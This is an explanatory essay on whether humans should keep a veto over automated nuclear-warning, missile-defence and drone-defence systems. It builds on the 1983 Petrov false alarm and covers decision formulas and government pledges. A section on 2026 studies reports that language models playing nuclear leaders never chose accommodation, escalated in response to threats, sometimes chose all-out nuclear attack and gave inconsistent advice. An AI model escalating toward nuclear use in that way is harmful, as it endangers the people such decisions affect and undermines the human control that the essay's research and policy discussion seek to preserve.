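Engineers could have written several launch rules with 1983 technology. The table applies four of them to historical false alarms and two imagined attacks. The 50-missile threshold is arbitrary.

| Rule | Oko, 1983: five missiles | NORAD simulation, November 1979: 1,400 missiles | Norwegian rocket, 1995: one missile | Real massive attack | Real attack with a few missiles |
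|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on any warning | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Fire only on 50 missiles or more | Holds | Fires | Holds | Fires | Holds |
| Fire only if satellites and radars agree | Holds | Holds | Probably holds | Fires after radar confirms | Fires after radar confirms |
| Fire only after nuclear explosions | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fires late, with surviving weapons | Fires late, with most weapons intact |

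Three of the four rules would have held fire in 1983. The threshold rule would have done so for the same reason Petrov did, because the warning showed too few missiles for a real first strike. Both the rule and Petrov's reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when a false alarm showed a large-scale attack.

Requiring satellites and radars to agree works better, but Soviet satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarines, so a submarine attack could never have satisfied the rule. Even if the sensors had correctly agreed about real missiles, such as those in the Soviet training launches of March 1980, a computer could not have determined from their data why the missiles were fired.

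Agreement between independent sensors is strong evidence of an attack because they rarely give false alarms at the same time. Suppose satellites and radars each produce one convincing false alarm a year, at random times. Two such alarms would fall within ten minutes of each other about once in 26,000 years. But a shared fault, such as a simulation or a broken communications link, could make both sensors seem to report an attack. If that happened once in a thousand years, it would cause about 26 times as many false confirmations as coincidence would.

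### Errors that nobody foresaw

Shared faults are the best argument for a human veto. Designers can only write a rule to catch an error if they foresee it, at least in outline. Oko's engineers had foreseen trouble with the sun and designed the system to avoid it, but sunlight still caused the false alarm.

Requiring radar to confirm a satellite warning needs less foresight, because the rule works however the satellite fails. But it assumes that data labelled "radar" came from a radar. If an error like NORAD's in November 1979 inserted simulated data just before the point where a computer compared its sensors, the computer would find that they agreed. People can improvise other checks, such as contacting the radar sites, without a written procedure.

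A person can also doubt the whole system. A program can do something similar if its designers give it the system's error rate. With the example figures used earlier, a program could have attached a note to Oko's warning that only about one such alarm in 28 would be genuine. But somebody has to supply those figures, and the Soviet military would probably have supplied flattering ones, whereas Petrov could judge for himself that the system was raw.

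Operators may find it harder to judge when newer detectors are wrong. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, a paper published by the Irregular Warfare Center, an American government body, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) argue that Petrov could overrule his console because he understood how Oko worked. They contrast him with an official who gets a 94% launch probability from a deep-learning model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The contrast is a little too sharp, because Petrov's strongest clue was the small number of missiles reported, which an official could also check without understanding the model.

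The 94% is the larger problem, because its meaning depends on how engineers trained the model, and the official needs someone in the room who knows this. If they used equal numbers of attacks and false alarms, a score of 94% means the evidence is about 16 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. If the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000 before considering the evidence, the probability that the attack is real would be about 1 in 640.

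The attacks in the training data would also have to be invented, since there are no real ones. Messmer (2025) warns in the Chatham House article *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that a system trained on other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. Officers have no experience of a real attack either, but they may recognize this limitation better than a model's score reflects it.

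### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into imaginary nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

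On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

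No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. GPT-5.2's win rate against the other models rose from zero in open-ended games to 75% in games with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 100% to a third. So replacing a person with a model doesn't remove the effects of time pressure.

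*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task and far more data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, added sentences that raised the pressure in some versions, and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

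The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

The models were inconsistent when the researchers asked each escalation question five times with the options shuffled. All five answers matched on only 43% of the questions, and fewer than four matched on a third of them. An adviser who asks a model once may therefore get an answer that the model would not repeat. The researchers used a setting that deliberately allows some randomness, so part of the inconsistency comes from the test and could be reduced.

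Payne's 21 games, each of which had to produce a winner, are too little evidence for Nazir and Imtiaz's conclusion that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons. Payne's models were competing for victory, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked models for recommendations, and the models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers. Neither study reports results for people in the same scenarios, so the figures cannot show that a human leader would have been safer. Jensen and colleagues do cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

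For Putin's claim, the more serious limit is that the models played leaders and advisers who had to choose an action, and nobody asked them to judge whether a warning was true, as Petrov had to. A fair test would give models and trained officers the same mix of false and real warnings, and count how often each believed a false one or dismissed a real one. The researchers would have to disguise the cases well, because Petrov's story is so widely published that a language model asked about five American missiles on a Soviet satellite system would probably recognise it.

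### What to protect, the person or the time

People who agree that Petrov did well recommend different reforms. Nazir and Imtiaz want to keep room for human judgment between an alert and a decision. They favour "default-to-delay", in which a warning system automatically slows the process when it receives anomalous data. They say Petrov applied this logic by instinct in 1983, but he gave a firm answer within minutes, before any radar could have detected a missile. A default-to-delay system would have waited for the radars. That would also have worked that night, without requiring anyone to be right so early. However, an enemy might deliberately create anomalies to slow the response to a real attack.

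Messmer worries that operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge an AI's decision. Having a person present gave little protection in the cases she cites, the Patriot shootdowns and Israel's use of Lavender, a system that identifies human targets in Gaza. She reports that Israeli operators lacked time to check Lavender's recommendations.

She also thinks AI could reduce the danger, because software that recognises patterns faster might leave leaders more time. Brookings accepts that very good AI might show more restraint than some people and could serve as a check on them. The safest version of this idea would let software report that a warning is probably false, but not raise an alarm or release a weapon. Such a program would have been useful in June 1980, when different command posts saw different numbers of missiles, but it could still do harm by persuading officers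 to dismiss a real attack.

The record of false alarms is stronger evidence for independent sensors and slower postures than for any particular kind of decision-maker. These safeguards complement a human veto because they give a person a second source to check a warning against and more time to check it.

### When a veto helps

The value of a veto can be written down. Take a system that would otherwise fire on every alarm, and suppose that a fraction *r* of its alarms are real. An operator rejects a fraction *c* of the false alarms, which is good, and a fraction *w* of the real ones, which is bad. With *F* and *M* again standing for the harm of a false shot and of a missed attack, the veto does more good than harm when

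*c*/*w* > (*r*/(1 − *r*)) × (*M*/*F*).

The left side is the operator's ability to tell false alarms from real ones. The right side is higher when real attacks are more common and when missing one does more harm. The figures below are illustrative, except for the nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Patriot record, the 37 deaths on the USS *Stark*, and the 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655.

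| Situation | Real attacks per false alarm | Harm of a missed attack compared with a false shot | How many times as often the operator must reject false alarms as real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alarm, peacetime | 1 to 27 | Equal | 0.04 |
| Patriot battery, Iraq 2003 | 9 to 2 | 10 times as great | 45 |
| Ship under missile attack | 19 to 1 | 10 times as great | 190 |
| Ship near an airline route, no fighting | 1 to 99 | 37 deaths against 290 | 0.001 |

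In the nuclear case, an officer who missed every real attack and caught only one false alarm in twenty would still do more good than harm. This result sounds absurd, but it shows that no machine should fire on such an alarm by itself. On a ship under attack, by contrast, even an operator who caught 90% of the false alarms would do net harm if he stopped more than about one justified shot in 200.

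The formula also shows why the conditions for a useful veto matter. An operator who has only the machine's verdict will tend to reject real and false alarms at the same rate, so *c* equals *w* and the veto helps only where the machine should not have been firing at all. To do better, he needs information that is both independent and trustworthy. Nazir and Imtiaz report that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media. An officer seeking confirmation outside his own system could have found that audio.

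The person with the veto also needs time to use the information. If time runs out, the default takes effect, so designers should choose the default by asking which mistake is worse in that setting.

A veto also has to be binding, and Petrov could only offer his superiors an opinion. If superiors follow an operator's judgement half the time, it does half as much good and half as much harm as a binding veto would.

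The last condition is that refusing must not be riskier for the operator's career than going along with the machine. Petrov believed nobody would have blamed him for passing the alarm on, and he was reprimanded after correctly rejecting it. An officer who expects blame for only one kind of mistake will avoid that kind whatever the evidence. An armed force can still punish a careless refusal, provided it judges the officer on what he could have known at the time.

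### Three kinds of weapon

The 1983 alarm is most instructive about nuclear launch, which can meet all of these conditions. Leaders have up to half an hour before incoming ICBMs land, satellite and radar data can be checked against each other, and launching nothing is a tolerable default if enough weapons will survive. The veto should work by requiring human approval for launch, so that silence, confusion or a dead telephone line never fires a missile.

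The table assumed that a missed attack and a mistaken launch do equal harm, but a government with a small, vulnerable arsenal may disagree. If its leaders thought a missed attack a hundred times as bad as a mistaken launch, the figure in the last column would rise from 0.04 to nearly 4, and a mediocre officer's veto might do more harm than good by their standards. Missiles that can survive a first strike therefore help protect the role of human judgement. Nazir and Imtiaz think there is no longer any margin for error in South Asia, where India and Pakistan have managed at least three nuclear crises.

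Some strategists see an advantage in removing people from launch decisions. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. But losing that control would also remove the chance to stop a launch after a false alarm. The Soviet officers and officials who rejected the automatic trigger in the 1980s evidently thought it more important to keep that chance.

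The case for a human veto is more mixed in ballistic missile defence. A missile with a range of 300 kilometres flies for about four minutes, so a crew may have a minute or two after the radar finds it. The harm of a false shot depends on where the interceptor goes. Automatic fire can be reasonable high above the atmosphere, where there are no airliners and firing at a false target mostly wastes an expensive interceptor, although another nuclear power might mistake the launch for an attack. A Patriot battery shares its airspace with friendly aircraft, so its crew needs a working link to the wider air picture for its veto to be of much use. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no such link and only one minute to decide.

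A veto over each shot usually comes too late when defending against missiles at close range. A subsonic missile covers the last two kilometres to a ship in about seven seconds, a supersonic one can do it in two or three, and holding fire can kill the crew. People can still decide beforehand when to switch the system to automatic and which directions it may fire in, and check whether friendly aircraft are due to land. They also need a quick way to stop it. On the *Gettysburg*, the officer in charge took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

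Operators often have more time to assess drones. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes over three minutes to cover ten kilometres, long enough to check a single target against a list of flights. If thirty arrive together, the operator has less than seven seconds for each. A veto also doesn't help when the radar misses a drone, as happened at Port Shuaiba.

### What governments have promised

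In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, five years of unofficial talks it convened with Beijing's Tsinghua University laid the groundwork. The understanding is a political statement, with no treaty text or inspections. Nazir and Imtiaz, writing in June 2026, object that it covers only the final decision and leaves out AI in the warning and communication systems that shape what leaders believe.

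The Soviet Union of 1983 would have complied with a promise to keep people in control of the decision to launch. Such a promise doesn't address the kind of error Petrov had to deal with, which was a false computer warning that five missiles were on the way.

Messmer proposes extending the understanding to all nuclear-armed states or, failing that, separate national statements. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have already said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear use. These promises are loose, and Nazir and Imtiaz point out that governments have no agreed definition of human control.

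American law is slightly more specific. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty. A 2023 bill would have barred federal money for any AI system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

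For conventional weapons, the United States relies on the Pentagon directive that calls for appropriate levels of human judgement. Its 2023 version exempts certain defensive systems from a special senior-level review. An operator supervises these systems, which protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption fits the arithmetic above fairly well, but it depends on supervisors who can recognise when to switch the system off.

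UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm. The General Assembly had voted 166 to 3 in December 2024, with Russia opposed, for further talks on autonomous weapons. A year later it adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, which both the United States and Russia voted against. Neither resolution is legally binding.

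Russia's votes fit poorly with Putin's use of the Petrov story. Fakti.bg's *Путин на „Валдай“*, a Bulgarian report of the speech, paraphrases him as saying that final decisions must remain human, but Vzglyad and Life.ru do not include this remark. Vesti's *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова* adds, after its account of the speech, that the Russian army actively uses weapons with AI in Ukraine.
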